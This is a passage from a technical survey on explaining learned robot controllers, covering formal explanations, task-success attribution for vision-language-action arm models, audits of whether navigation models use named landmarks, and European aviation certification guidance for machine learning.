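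*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) frees many inputs at once. In the example with three distance sensors, the total of 3.5 is 2.0 above the threshold. Freeing the front sensor can lower the total by at most 1.8, the left by 0.9 and the right by 0.8. The two side sensors together can lower it by at most 1.7, which is less than 2.0, so a single calculation frees both. In a real network, the method must first compute linear bounds on these effects, and it recomputes them after each batch.

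For a convolutional network that classifies traffic signs, FAME kept an average of 322 pixels and took 7.4 seconds. VeriX+, the improved version of VeriX presented in *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024), kept 338 and took 185 seconds. FAME also produced explanations for a small residual network, a deeper design that made the exact method run out of time or memory. On this network, the first round freed only about 5 of the 1,024 pixels, while repeated rounds freed an average of 476 and took 32 minutes per image. Over half the image was still in the explanation, even though each free pixel could change by less than 1%. An explanation that large is correct but gives an engineer little idea of what the network relies on.

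*Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) allows explanations to include conditions that relate several inputs to each other, rather than only list fixed inputs. For the three-sensor robot, one such condition is that the left and right readings add up to more than 1.5. That would reveal the dangerous behaviour for a range of side readings, while the original explanation covers only 0.9 and 0.8.

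Verifiers can now handle much larger networks. In *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) computed guaranteed bounds for an image classifier with 13.6 million neurons. An explanation would require many of these calculations, and the bounds would have to be tight enough to leave a useful number of pixels out of the explanation. Manganaris and colleagues still describe large, complex policies as a bottleneck for formal verification. For now, proved explanations are most practical for controllers like the TurtleBot's, which have a small network and few sensor readings.

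## Manipulation models: measuring an input by its effect on task success

A vision-language-action model is a learned controller that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and can do many tasks with one network. Engineers usually start with a model that answers questions about pictures and train it further on recordings of robots. *STAR* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) traces the approach to RT-2. Later examples include OpenVLA, which anyone can download, and the π series, of which π0.5 appears most often below. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) studies models with 450 million to 7 billion parameters.

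The model cuts each image into patches and the instruction into words or parts of words, and turns each piece into a list of numbers called a token. Many models also receive the position of the arm. Attention layers then pass information between tokens. OpenVLA generates an action piece by piece, as a language model generates words. π0.5 has a separate component that starts from random numbers and refines them into a short sequence of movements called an action chunk. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk before the model receives new images.

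Researchers often test these models on LIBERO, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm works at a table. Its four main suites have ten tasks each. In the Object suite, the arm puts a named grocery item in a basket. In the Goal suite, the scene stays the same and only the instruction identifies the task. The Spatial suite varies where objects stand, and the Long suite, also called LIBERO-10, has tasks that combine several steps. OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs eight movements at a time, succeeded in 91% to 99% of runs on each suite when Grant and colleagues tested it.

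### Why the next action can mislead

Most methods in the earlier sections score an input by its effect on a single output. This can rank inputs wrongly for an arm that needs hundreds of steps to finish a task. For example, blanking a camera early in the approach might shift the hand by 4 centimetres. If each later query to the model halves the remaining error, the error is about a millimetre after five queries and the grasp succeeds. Blanking the same camera as the gripper closes might shift the hand by only 1 centimetre, but there is no time to correct it and the robot misses the object. Scoring by immediate effect would rate the early image as four times as important as the later one, even though only the loss of the later one makes the task fail.

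Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, therefore measure how an input affects the success of the whole task. They applied their method to OpenVLA-OFT on 30 tasks from the Spatial, Object and Goal suites. It works as follows:

1. Record one successful run with all inputs intact.
2. Split the run into phases at points where the movement changes. For each dimension of the action, the method compares the average before and after a candidate point.
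3. Pair each phase with each of four inputs: the outside camera, the wrist camera, the arm's own state and the instruction. Each pair, such as "wrist camera in phase 2", is a block.
4. Choose some blocks to replace and rerun the task from the same starting state. An average image replaces a camera image, an average reading replaces the arm's state, and an empty text replaces the instruction.
5. Compute each block's Shapley value, with the blocks as players and success as the payoff.

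The size of a change in step 2 is

$$C = \sqrt{\frac{n_1 n_2}{n_1+n_2}}\;\big|\bar a_1 - \bar a_2\big|$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of time steps before and after the point, and $\bar a_1$ and $\bar a_2$ are the average actions, scaled by their standard deviation. If the hand moves left at −1 for 40 steps and then right at +1 for 40 steps, *C* is √20 × 2, or about 8.9. This is above the threshold of 5, so a new phase begins. The model receives new inputs only every eight steps, so the method moves each boundary to the nearest multiple of eight. The 30 tasks had three to six phases, and therefore 12 to 24 blocks.

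In step 4, the model receives new images from wherever the arm has ended up, not the stored images of the original run. An early mistake can therefore grow, or later inputs can correct it.

### Shapley values of success

With 20 blocks there are about a million possible combinations, so Kim and Park sample 128 random orders. For each order, they begin with every block replaced and restore the blocks one at a time, rerunning the task after each change. The score of block *b* is

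$$\hat\phi_b = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{\ell=1}^{128}\big[\,Y(P_\ell \cup \{b\}) - Y(P_\ell)\,\big]$$

where $P_\ell$ is the set of blocks that come before *b* in order ℓ, and *Y* is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails. If restoring a block never does harm, exactly one block in each order turns failure into success, and a block's score is the share of orders in which it is that block.

Suppose a robot needs its wrist camera early in a task and either of its two cameras later, which gives three blocks of input. Restoring the early block makes the task succeed if at least one later block has already been restored. This happens in four of the six possible orders, so the early block scores 2/3. Restoring a given later block makes the task succeed in only one order, so each scores 1/6. The simpler leave-one-out method, which replaces one block at a time and keeps the rest intact, scores the early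 block 1 and both later blocks 0, because the robot can succeed with either later block.

In 25 of the 30 tasks, the input with the highest score changed between phases. In the Goal suite, for instance, the instruction mattered most early on, and the wrist camera and the arm's state became more important later. Of the 92 changes in the leading input or inputs, 37 brought in a completely new leader, while in the other 55 an input only joined or left a tie. Sampling error may account for some changes. With 128 orders, the estimated score of a block whose true score is 0.1 has a standard error of almost 0.03, so the ranking of two blocks with similar scores is uncertain.

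The choice of replacement mattered less than it did for the Pac-Man heatmaps, where changing from black to noise reversed the result. When Kim and Park used grey images, blur or noise instead of average images, the rankings still correlated at 0.73 to 0.82.

Two tests checked the rankings. The deletion test replaced the one to five highest-ranked blocks and measured the loss of success. The insertion test kept only those blocks and replaced everything else. Higher scores are better in both tests.

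| Ranking method | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values of success | 0.810 | 0.104 |
| Shapley values within one phase at a time | 0.796 | 0.082 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.780 | 0.017 |
| Immediate change in the action | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| Random order | 0.278 | 0.005 |

Ranking by success was clearly better than ranking by the immediate change in the action, but it was not clearly better than leave-one-out at deletion. This may be because, as in the three-block example, both methods rank the early wrist-camera block first, and replacing that block alone makes the robot fail. Insertion requires a set of blocks that is enough for the task, and leave-one-out cannot distinguish a useful block that has a substitute from a useless one, since both score zero.

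All the insertion scores are low because the test keeps at most five of the 12 to 24 blocks. A robot that needs at least one camera in each of five phases would have no block left for the instruction. Most of the time, the model also receives average images, which are unlike anything in its training data. The scores are therefore useful for comparing methods, but they don't show that five blocks are enough to run the robot.

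The reruns also confirm that later inputs can rescue a task. For pairs of blocks that could partly substitute for each other, replacing the earlier block made the hand drift away from its original path, with the average distance growing from 2.4 to 10.5 centimetres. In 62.5% of the pairs examined for recovery, the later block still helped the task succeed without bringing the hand back to that path.

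Kim and Park also report that later blocks in such pairs added 3.3 times as much to task success when the earlier block was missing (0.082 compared with 0.025). They had selected the pairs for showing this pattern, which by itself would produce some increase. In new runs on 38 of the pairs, the effect remained but was less consistent.

### What the reruns add to simulation testing

The method needs 128 reruns for every block, plus 128 with all blocks replaced. That is 1,664 runs for a task with 12 blocks and 3,200 for one with 24. Covering all 30 tasks with one type of replacement takes about 78,000 runs.

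An engineer could do a lot of ordinary testing with that many runs. Leave-one-out is already an ordinary fault test, since it measures what happens if the wrist camera fails during the grasp. Even with 50 runs for each of 20 blocks, it would take 1,000 runs instead of 2,688, and it did about as well at deletion. It also matches likely faults more closely than Shapley does, because about half of the Shapley reruns remove at least half of the blocks, which would seldom happen on a working robot.

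The extra runs are most useful for finding backup inputs. A leave-one-out score of zero could mean that the robot never uses a camera, or that another camera can take over. An engineer deciding whether to remove the camera or to test both cameras failing together needs to know which. Splitting the run into phases matters less if the aim is only to find the most important input. Treating each input as a single block for the whole run takes just 640 reruns, and replacing the top-ranked input reduced success by 0.915, compared with 0.948 when the run was split into phases.

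Neither version measures safety. A run in which the arm knocks over a glass on the way to the bowl counts as a success if the bowl reaches the plate. The engineer could set *Y* to 1 only if the robot also meets a safety requirement. The scores also come from one model in simulation, with one starting state and one successful run per task, so they may change if the objects start in different positions.

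Formal verification is not yet a practical alternative because these models consist largely of attention layers, which already hindered proofs about the much simpler braking car.

### A gradient method that highlights image corners

*GRAF-VLA* produces a heatmap without reruns. It explains Evo-1, a model that refines random numbers into movements over 32 steps. At each attention layer, the method multiplies the attention between two tokens by the gradient of the output with respect to that attention, and discards negative results. It then combines the results over all layers and all 32 steps, which takes one backward pass through the network. The heatmap shows where in the image relevant information is, which the blocks for whole cameras cannot show.

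The tests of the heatmaps did use complete runs, on 40 LIBERO tasks and the 50 tasks of Meta-World, another simulated benchmark. Each time the model received new images, the testers either removed the highest-scoring patches inside the network or kept only those patches, then let the robot act. They compared the method with choosing patches at random and with a simpler heatmap that averages the attention in early layers. The table gives the success rates. If a heatmap is good, the rate should be low when the testers remove its top patches and high when they keep only those patches.

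| Test | Random patches | Attention only | Attention and gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World, top 10% removed | 65.8% | 35.4% | 18.8% |
| Meta-World, only top 30% kept | 12.6% | 22.8% | 47.8% |
| LIBERO, top 10% removed | 84.5% | 41.5% | 59.5% |
| LIBERO, only top 30% kept | 4.8% | 56.0% | 37.0% |
| LIBERO, only top 70% kept | 80.0% | 80.8% | 86.0% |

The gradients helped considerably on Meta-World, but on LIBERO plain attention was better at picking out a few important patches. The comparison also somewhat favours the new method, because its developers tuned its settings on success rates in such tests but left the attention method at its published settings.

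On Meta-World, removing the top 40% of patches changed the next action chunk by 19.03 units when the attention method chose them and by 18.05 when the gradient method did. But removing the gradient method's patches made the robot fail more often. An engineer who compared the two heatmaps only by how much the next action changed would have preferred the one that was less informative about task success.

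Some heatmaps also highlight a corner of the image unrelated to the task. These corners are the uninformative patches mentioned earlier, where *GRAF-VLA* suggests the model stores information about the whole scene. In two LIBERO runs, the corner highlight was faint at first and became strong once the gripper was close to the objects or had grasped one. A Meta-World run with a puck and a hole had no such highlight, which *GRAF-VLA* attributes in its supplement to the simplicity of the scene. But the main text shows highlighted corners in another Meta-World run, with a single tap to close, so a simple scene does not always prevent them.

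The researchers say they haven't tested the storage explanation directly. A simple test would be to remove only the corner patches and compare the effect with that of removing the same number of randomly chosen patches.

### Success with a missing instruction or a hidden object

A camera gets a high score whether the robot uses the image to find the object or only to recognise the scene and reach for the place where the object always stood in training. Even a correct score does not distinguish these two strategies, which both succeed as long as nobody moves anything.

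The effect of an instruction on task success depends on whether the scene also reveals the task. With an empty instruction, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 96% of runs on the Object suite, where the scene reveals the task, but in only 12% on the Goal suite, where it does not. Grant and colleagues also told π0.5 not to do a task, and it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 runs.

*VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) hid parts of the camera images by filling them with the background colour, and reported the resulting success rates on the Object suite.

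| Model | Nothing hidden | Requested object hidden | Robot hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 98.6% | 94.2% | 63.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 99.8% | 57.0% | 96.0% |
| π0.5 | 95.6% | 13.0% | 26.4% |
| OpenVLA | 70.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

X-VLA picked up objects that were barely visible and put them in the basket almost every time. The coloured patch may have left a faint outline, but more likely the rest of the scene was enough to determine where to reach. The low success rates for π0.5 and OpenVLA don't prove that those models use the object's position, since a model may need the object to be visible for some other reason.

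Shi and colleagues also blocked connections inside the models, with 200 runs per suite. Blocking π0.5's access to the image while it generated actions cut its success rate to between 0% and 4%. Blocking its direct access to the text left success at 96.5% to 99% on the Goal, Spatial and Object suites, but reduced it from 93.5% to 39% on the Long suite. Most of that loss came from blocking two formatting markers at the beginning and end of the text. When only the words of the instruction were blocked, success was 86%.

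The formatting matters for OpenVLA as well. Its success fell to zero on every suite without the text, but blocking the text also removed a fixed question that surrounds every instruction. The model may have failed because it needs the instruction or because it had never received a prompt in any other form.

Tests with the objects moved lead to a different conclusion from the results for π0.5, which might suggest that the direct connection from text to action is harmless and nearly useless.

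### Moved objects and instruction shortcuts

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six models on five tasks from the Object suite. They recorded where the gripper first closed, which is more informative than whether the task succeeded. In one test, they swapped the positions of the requested object and another object but kept the instruction the same. A robot that uses the camera to find the requested object should go to its new position.

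A robot that goes to the old position may be recognising the scene and repeating the movement it learned there, or it may be associating the object's name with a place. To distinguish these shortcuts, a second test kept the scene unchanged but requested a different object in it, one that had stood elsewhere in training. A robot that relies on the scene goes to that scene's usual target, while one that relies on the name goes to where the newly requested object used to stand. The table gives the share of runs in which the gripper first closed at each place.

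| Model | Object moved: old place | Object moved: the object | New request: scene's usual target | New request: named object's old place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| TurboVLA | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 100% | 0% | 83.5% | 15% |
| π0-FAST | 99.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 95.5% |
| π0 | 98.5% | 0% | 0% | 98.5% |
| π0.5 | 60.5% | 21% | 18% | 78.5% |

The first three models mostly follow the scene, and the π models mostly follow the name, which Zhang and colleagues call an instruction shortcut. Almost none of this is visible in ordinary success rates, which range from 85.5% to 97.7% for the six models on the original LIBERO tasks.

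An attention heatmap would not necessarily reveal the shortcut either. In π0.5, the attention from the object's name to the image follows the object when it moves, and is on average 6.4 times as strong on the object as over the whole image. Someone checking that heatmap would see the right object highlighted while the arm reached for the wrong place.

To find out why, Zhang and colleagues blocked two routes from the instruction to the action. In the visual route, image tokens receive the object's name and pass on its location. In the direct route, the instruction reaches the action tokens without going through the image. They used a stricter count here, excluding tasks where the moved object stood at another object's training location. The unmodified π0.5 reached the moved object in 29 of 200 runs. Blocking the visual route reduced this to 0, while blocking the direct route raised it to 64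 and increased full task success from 15 to 81 runs.

In the original scenes, π0.5 reached the object in 249 of 250 runs with the direct route blocked and in 213 of 250 with the visual route blocked. Blocking one route at a time makes both look unimportant because, like the two lane lines in the steering tests, they duplicate each other as long as the object is where it was in training. Once the object moves, the routes direct the robot to different places. An attribution made only on familiar scenes cannot detect this fault, however accurate it is, even if it uses Shapley values.

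Zhang and colleagues used these findings to correct the model without retraining it. At each step in generating a movement, they compute each route's contribution, multiply the visual one by five and subtract the direct one. Across all ten Object tasks with moved objects, this raised the success rate from 16.6% to 40.8%. On the original tasks, the success rate fell from 96.7% to 95.2%, and each query took about 50% longer. The correction did not help with the barbecue sauce, whose name had not drawn the model's attention to the right object.

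Success depends on how far testers move the object. When the old place was left empty, π0.5 reached every target that had moved less than 20 centimetres, 55% of those that had moved 20 to 30 centimetres, and 24% of those that had moved further. This may explain why π0.5 succeeded when an object was moved in a test on a real arm. Grant and colleagues trained it on seven tabletop tasks and then moved an object by 10 to 15 centimetres, and the arm went to the new position. When they replaced part of the network's internal activity with a recording from before the move, the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials, so the recorded activity was tied to a location on the table and not to the object. Tests that moved objects by only 15 centimetres would probably have missed the shortcut in simulation too.

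## Navigation models: an audit of eight released systems

A robot told to "turn slight left and move towards the black chair" may move correctly without finding the chair, because the first three words already give the direction. *Do Navigation VLA Models Ground What They Are Told?* (Sun, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tests whether eight released navigation models use the objects named in their instructions. All eight are vision-language-action models, like those that control robot arms, but they move the whole robot.

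Developers usually measure how often a navigation model completes a route. *Ground Slow, Move Fast* (Wei, Wan and colleagues, 2025) tested several models in simulated buildings they had not seen in training. On one set of routes, DualVLN, the navigation model of InternVLA-N1, stopped within 3 metres of the goal in 64.3% of runs, compared with 56.9% for StreamVLN and 47.0% for Uni-NaVid. All three are in the audit. A robot told to turn left at a chair can succeed on this measure by following the corridor or the word "left", so a success rate is poor evidence that it recognised the chair.

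### Landmark masks and three kinds of heatmap

Sun and colleagues assembled 7,228 samples from existing navigation benchmarks. Each sample contains an instruction, a phrase from it that names one physical object (the landmark), the current camera image, earlier images, and reference actions for the next few movements. A mask marks the landmark's pixels. If the landmark is a chair, the mask in the earlier images marks only that particular chair.

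The team computed three heatmaps for every model: one from attention, one from gradients and one that multiplies the two.

To decide whether a heatmap falls on the landmark, the team compared the share of the heatmap inside the landmark's mask with the average share inside copies of the mask shifted to other parts of the image. If the chair's mask contains 15% of the heatmap and the shifted copies contain 9% on average, the difference is 6 percentage points. This prevents large objects from scoring well just because of their size. It may not fully correct for position, since a heatmap that is always brightest in the middle would score well on any landmark the robot is already facing.

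Six of the eight models receive both current and past images, so the team examined the current image, the past images and both together. The other two models receive only the current image. This gives 20 combinations of model and images, and three heatmaps for each combination give 60 comparisons.

### A weak link with acceptable actions

The heatmap fell on the landmark in 11.4% to 65.4% of samples, depending on the comparison. If a model needs the landmark to choose its action, the heatmap should fall there more often when the action is acceptable. The team measured this link as

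$$P(\text{on landmark} \mid \text{acceptable action}) - P(\text{on landmark} \mid \text{unacceptable action})$$

The values ranged from −0.049 to 0.046, with 28 positive and 32 negative. Only two positive values passed the significance test. Both were for StreamVLN's gradient heatmaps, with 0.046 for the current image and 0.041 for current and past images together.

Even a link of 0.046 is of little practical use. StreamVLN's gradient heatmap fell on the landmark in 38.9% of samples. If half of all actions are acceptable, a link of 0.046 means the heatmap fell on the landmark for 41.2% of acceptable actions and 36.6% of unacceptable ones. An action whose heatmap falls on the landmark is then acceptable 53% of the time, compared with 50% for all actions. A shortage of data does not explain the weak links. With 7,228 independent samples split evenly between acceptable and unacceptable actions,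 the standard error would be about 0.012, so a link of 0.1 would have been easy to detect.

The estimators also disagreed with one another. The table gives the share of samples in which the heatmap fell on the landmark, with the link in brackets.

| Model and images | Attention | Gradient | Attention × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniVLA, current | 51.7% (+0.026) | 13.8% (−0.020) | 51.4% (+0.021) |
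| Uni-NaVid, past | 47.1% (−0.039) | 34.4% (+0.014) | 47.7% (−0.030) |
| StreamVLN, past | 45.5% (+0.010) | 55.4% (+0.027) | 44.3% (+0.007) |
| TIC-VLA, past | 52.4% (−0.049) | 41.9% (−0.028) | 38.2% (−0.022) |

For OmniVLA and Uni-NaVid, attribution to the landmark appears to go with better or worse actions depending on the estimator. The negative attention values for Uni-NaVid and TIC-VLA passed the significance test, so an engineer could find statistical support for claiming that these models do worse when they attend to the landmark.

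For the black chair, heatmap accuracy and action quality did not match in six of the eight models. Five chose an acceptable action although their heatmaps missed the chair, while Uni-NaVid's heatmap fell on the chair but its action was unacceptable. VAMOS failed on both measures, and only InternVLA-N1 passed on both.

### Blanking out the landmark and a matched region

When the NVIDIA team tested its steering network, it shifted whatever the heatmap had highlighted. Sun and colleagues instead edited the object named in the instruction, regardless of the heatmap. They blanked out the landmark and measured how much the model's output changed, then did the same with a region of the same shape elsewhere in the image. If *f* is the model, *x* its normal input and *D* the distance between two outputs, the effect is

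$$E = D\big(f(x),\, f(x_{\text{landmark blank}})\big) - D\big(f(x),\, f(x_{\text{control blank}})\big)$$

Suppose a robot normally turns 20 degrees left, but turns 12 degrees with the chair blanked out and 18 degrees with a chair-shaped piece of wall blanked out instead. The changes are 8 and 2 degrees, so *E* is 6. Without the wall control, an engineer could mistake a general sensitivity to damaged images for a response to the chair.

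The team also blanked out whole images to check that the models respond to their cameras at all. All of them did, though this is a weak test because any change in the output counts as a response.

InternVLA-N1 has two kinds of output, which the team analysed separately, so there are 23 configurations instead of 20. The average effect was positive in 10 and negative in 13. Six of the positive effects passed the significance test. Each model's effects are in its own units, so comparing their sizes does not show which model relies on landmarks most.

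Whichever images the team edited, InternVLA-N1's continuous output responded more to the landmark than to the control, while its discrete output responded more to the control. Wei and colleagues describe a planner that either picks a point in the image to drive to or adjusts the view, for example by turning 15 degrees. If these are the two kinds of output, the landmark may matter more for choosing a destination than for deciding where to look next. Testing only one output would give a misleading result for the whole robot.

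### How well attribution and intervention agree

The team then tested whether the landmark had a larger effect in samples where the heatmap of attention multiplied by the gradient was more concentrated on it. They calculated Spearman correlations, which compare how two measures rank the samples. The correlations were positive in all 23 configurations but ranged only from 0.016 to 0.182, with a median of 0.047.

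If both measures were normally distributed, a correlation of 0.047 would mean that the sample with the higher attribution score also has the larger effect in 51.6% of randomly chosen pairs. For OmniVLA, which had the highest correlation, the figure would be 56%. Part of the disagreement may come from the intervention, because the effect in a single sample also depends on what is in the control region.

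Zhang and colleagues computed attribution for robot arms by blurring parts of the image. This method might agree better with interventions, since blurring is itself one. But it requires running the model many times for each decision, and a navigation model may have a long history of images to blur.

Heatmaps can find important pixels despite the weak correlation. *Explaining Navigation Decisions* (Yao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared masking the regions a heatmap highlighted with masking random ones. With the paper's own heatmap method and a model called NaVILA, hiding the highlighted regions made the chosen action about 27% less likely than hiding random ones did. Older methods also beat random masks on the same routes, but by smaller margins. A heatmap can therefore correctly show that a model relies on a doorway, even if the model makes little use of the chair it is supposed to approach.

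Yao and colleagues also used heatmaps to explain failures. One robot had to pass a stove but turned towards it. Attribution was high for the word "stove" and low for "passing by", which they interpret as a sign that the robot ignored the action phrase. An intervention test could check this by rewording the phrase and seeing whether the robot still turns towards the stove.

### Conclusions with and without the intervention

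An evaluator who saw only the heatmaps would probably choose StreamVLN as the model that relies on landmarks. Its link with acceptable actions was positive for every estimator and every set of images, and it had the only two supported positive links. TIC-VLA would look much worse because it had a supported negative link (−0.049) on past images.

The intervention does not support this ranking. On average, StreamVLN responded more to the control region than to the landmark, whether the team edited the current image, the past images or both. TIC-VLA responded more to the landmark when the team edited past images. The evaluator should therefore withdraw the claim about StreamVLN and should not reject TIC-VLA on the basis of its heatmaps.

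With both kinds of evidence, the evaluator could say that six configurations respond more to the named object than to a matched region. This wouldn't prove that they follow the instruction, because a chair in the robot's path affects its movement even if the instruction doesn't mention the chair. To test this, the evaluator could repeat the edits with an instruction that names a different object. If the chair's effect stays the same, the robot is probably treating the chair as an obstacle.

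### What the blanked-out region can still reveal

For the other 17 configurations, the audit does not show that the model ignores the landmark. The control region may contain something just as important, such as the doorway the robot has to drive through. Other cues, such as a table beside the chair, may also be enough to locate the landmark.

Blanking out an object also leaves its outline. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that an image classifier could recognise missing sunglasses from the shape of the black or grey patch covering them. To isolate the influence of the shape, they cut the mask into four pieces and swapped them around, which covers the same area without preserving the outline.

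The position of a blank region can also be informative. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that has to determine whether an object is on the left or the right. If the object's pixels are missing, the hole's position gives the answer. A navigation model driving to a chair needs much the same information, and a chair-shaped hole still shows where the chair is.

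The matched control does not remove this problem and may add to it. When the evaluator blanks out a chair-shaped region elsewhere, the image contains the real chair and a shape that resembles a second one. Blanking out the chair could therefore change the output too little, and blanking out the other region could change it too much. Both errors would lower *E*. Filling the region with a noisy blend of the surrounding pixels, as Rong and colleagues recommend, makes the outline harder to detect.

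### From single decisions to whole routes

The audit scored single decisions, but a robot may correct a small error at the next step, as the reruns with robot arms showed. Zhu, Qi and colleagues had already tried a similar intervention over whole routes with six older indoor models (*Diagnosing Vision-and-Language Navigation*, 2021). They masked the objects mentioned in the instruction at every viewpoint and, in a control trial, masked the same number of random objects.

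Masking the named objects reduced the success rate by 5% to 24% of its original value, depending on the model, while masking random objects reduced it by 3% to 20%. The named objects mattered more for all six models, but only by two to five percentage points. This difference might be partly due to size, because Zhu and colleagues matched the number of objects but not their area. Masking the object words in the instruction reduced success more, by 20% to 48%. The models therefore seem to have used those words for more than finding the objects in the image.

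### Changing the instruction at a fork

*NavBind* (Sun, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a study by the same team from a month before the landmark audit, kept the images fixed and changed the instruction. It used pairs of recorded routes that share a stretch and then separate. At the fork, the model receives the same images, history and description of the route so far in both cases, but the instruction ends with directions for branch A in one and branch B in the other. The team built 3,252 such cases and tested four models, including Uni-NaVid and StreamVLN.

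Because a model's preferences can shift without changing its chosen action, the team also measured probabilities. For the correct actions $G_A$ on branch A, the effect of the instruction is

$$d_A = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\log p(G_A \mid \text{instruction A}) - \log p(G_A \mid \text{instruction B})\Big]$$

where *N* is the number of action tokens. The effect for branch B has the same form. In the table, the increase in probability is per token, averaged over both branches and all forks. The last column gives the share of forks where the matching instruction made the correct actions more likely on both branches.

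| Model | Reported route success | Same actions under both instructions | Increase in probability of correct actions | Both branches more likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uni-NaVid | 56.1% | 85.8% | 1% | 29.2% |
| StreamVLN | 54.4% | 32.4% | 131% | 80.4% |
| JanusVLN | 51.4% | 30.8% | 44% | 72.9% |
| FutureNav | 54.5% | 25.5% | 55% | 70.6% |

Uni-NaVid usually did the same thing whichever branch the instruction described. Both branches became more likely at 29.2% of forks, close to the 25% expected if its probabilities had shifted at random.

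Sun and colleagues conclude that a higher success rate does not imply that a model follows instructions more faithfully. Uni-NaVid is the most striking example, but whether it ranks first depends on which success rate one uses. In the comparison by Wei and colleagues, it succeeded on 48.7% of the same benchmark's routes, while StreamVLN succeeded on 52.9%. StreamVLN and FutureNav are better evidence for the conclusion, because their success rates are almost equal but the instruction affects StreamVLN's probabilities much more than FutureNav's.

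A change of action is also weak evidence on its own that a model is responding to the instruction. FutureNav and JanusVLN changed their actions most often when the instruction changed. But when the directions for the next branch stayed the same and only the route by which the robot had arrived changed, FutureNav kept the same actions in 28% of cases and JanusVLN in 25%, compared with 51% for StreamVLN. Some of their apparent response to instructions may therefore be general instability.

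The heatmaps could also mislead an evaluator here. The team compared the top quarter of each heatmap under the two instructions, dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. For gradient heatmaps, this overlap was 0.454 for Uni-NaVid and 0.420 for StreamVLN, so the highlighted regions moved almost as much in Uni-NaVid, even though it mostly ignored the change in instruction. This is probably because each gradient heatmap explained the correct actions for its own branch. The heatmap can change because the team chose a different action to explain, even if the model would not have taken it.

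StreamVLN responds strongly to instructions at forks, but on average it responds no more to landmarks than to other regions. It may rely more on words such as "left" and "right" than on object names. Consistent with this, it repeated the same actions at 26.7% of forks between a left and a right turn, compared with 37.2% of forks between going forward and turning left.

A simulation could test directly whether a robot uses the landmark in its instructions. The tester would remove the direction words, leave "move towards the black chair", and run the whole route twice, once with the chair on each side of the room. A robot that uses the landmark should go to the chair both times. The tester could also use these runs to count collisions, which neither audit measured. Formal verification is no more practical for navigation models than for the models that control robot arms.

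## What European aviation and machinery rules ask for as evidence

In Europe, a company that wants to put a learned controller in an aircraft has to convince the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) as well as its own engineers. EASA describes the evidence it expects in a concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 02, 2024), whose use cases include an automatic taxiing system studied with Boeing.

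### Status in late 2026

The concept paper is guidance, but EASA can make such guidance binding for a particular project. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), a special condition, requires applicants to show that they meet every applicable objective in the concept paper's first issue. EASA wrote the condition after companies proposed neural networks in certification projects, because its specifications for small aeroplanes did not adequately cover explainability.

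EASA is still preparing formal rules for AI. On 10 November 2025, it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* reports a three-month consultation period and says a second proposal, planned for 2026, would connect the general specifications to the rules for each area of aviation. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper for comment until 12 August. At a conference in September, EASA (2026) still presented both documents as proposals. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) reports that ED-324, the first aviation standard dedicated to AI, was also unfinished in June, with a target date of December 2026.

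Issue 02 covers only some of the controllers described in earlier sections. It covers Level 1 systems, which assist a person who makes the decisions, and Level 2 systems, which can act automatically while a person watches and can override them, as a pilot could with a taxiing network. EASA left Level 3 systems, which act with only remote monitoring or no human involvement, to later guidance. Issue 02 also excludes reinforcement learning, which produced the four-legged robot's controllers. The proposed Issue 03 covers both Level 3 systems and reinforcement learning.

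EASA does not accept systems that keep learning in operation. For now, it also excludes learned components that would need assurance level A or B, the two highest, which apply to the most critical functions. It told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that the proposed rules also limit how critical a learned component's function can be and prevent learning in operation.

### What an applicant has to show

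The objectives in Issue 02 amount to roughly the following steps:

1. Describe the system, its users, its operating conditions and the consequences of a failure.
2. Define the operational design domain, meaning the range of conditions the network has to handle, such as times of day and altitudes. Collect data that covers this domain and divide it into separate sets for training, validation and testing.
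3. Train the network, give a bound on how much worse it could perform on new data, and check how much the result depends on random variation in training.
4. Measure the trained network's performance on the test data. Test it against its requirements, with sensor noise, in bad weather, outside its domain and on inputs designed to mislead it.
5. Convert the network for the onboard computer, show that the conversion preserves its important properties, and test it with the actual sensors.
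6. Provide explanations for engineers, authorities and accident investigators, and for the crew where they need them. Record enough data in operation to reconstruct what happened.
7. If the evidence on learning or explainability is incomplete, decide whether the system needs extra protection, such as a monitor that switches to a conventional backup.

EASA considers explanation impractical until the work on training and testing has given confidence in the network's performance, so persuasive heatmaps cannot make up for poor test results.

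Test coverage is a large part of the work. EASA suggests dividing the domain into multidimensional boxes and counting the data points in each. Ten conditions with ten ranges each give 10 billion boxes. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes producing evidence of complete coverage in such spaces as a significant engineering hurdle.

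EASA also describes a weaker standard for the network's performance, coverage of all pairs of conditions. The same example has 45 pairs of conditions with 100 combinations each, or 4,500 in total, and a single test can cover 45 of them. The taxiing network had trouble with shadows only in the afternoon under a clear sky, so these tests would probably have included that combination. They could still miss a fault that requires three conditions at once.

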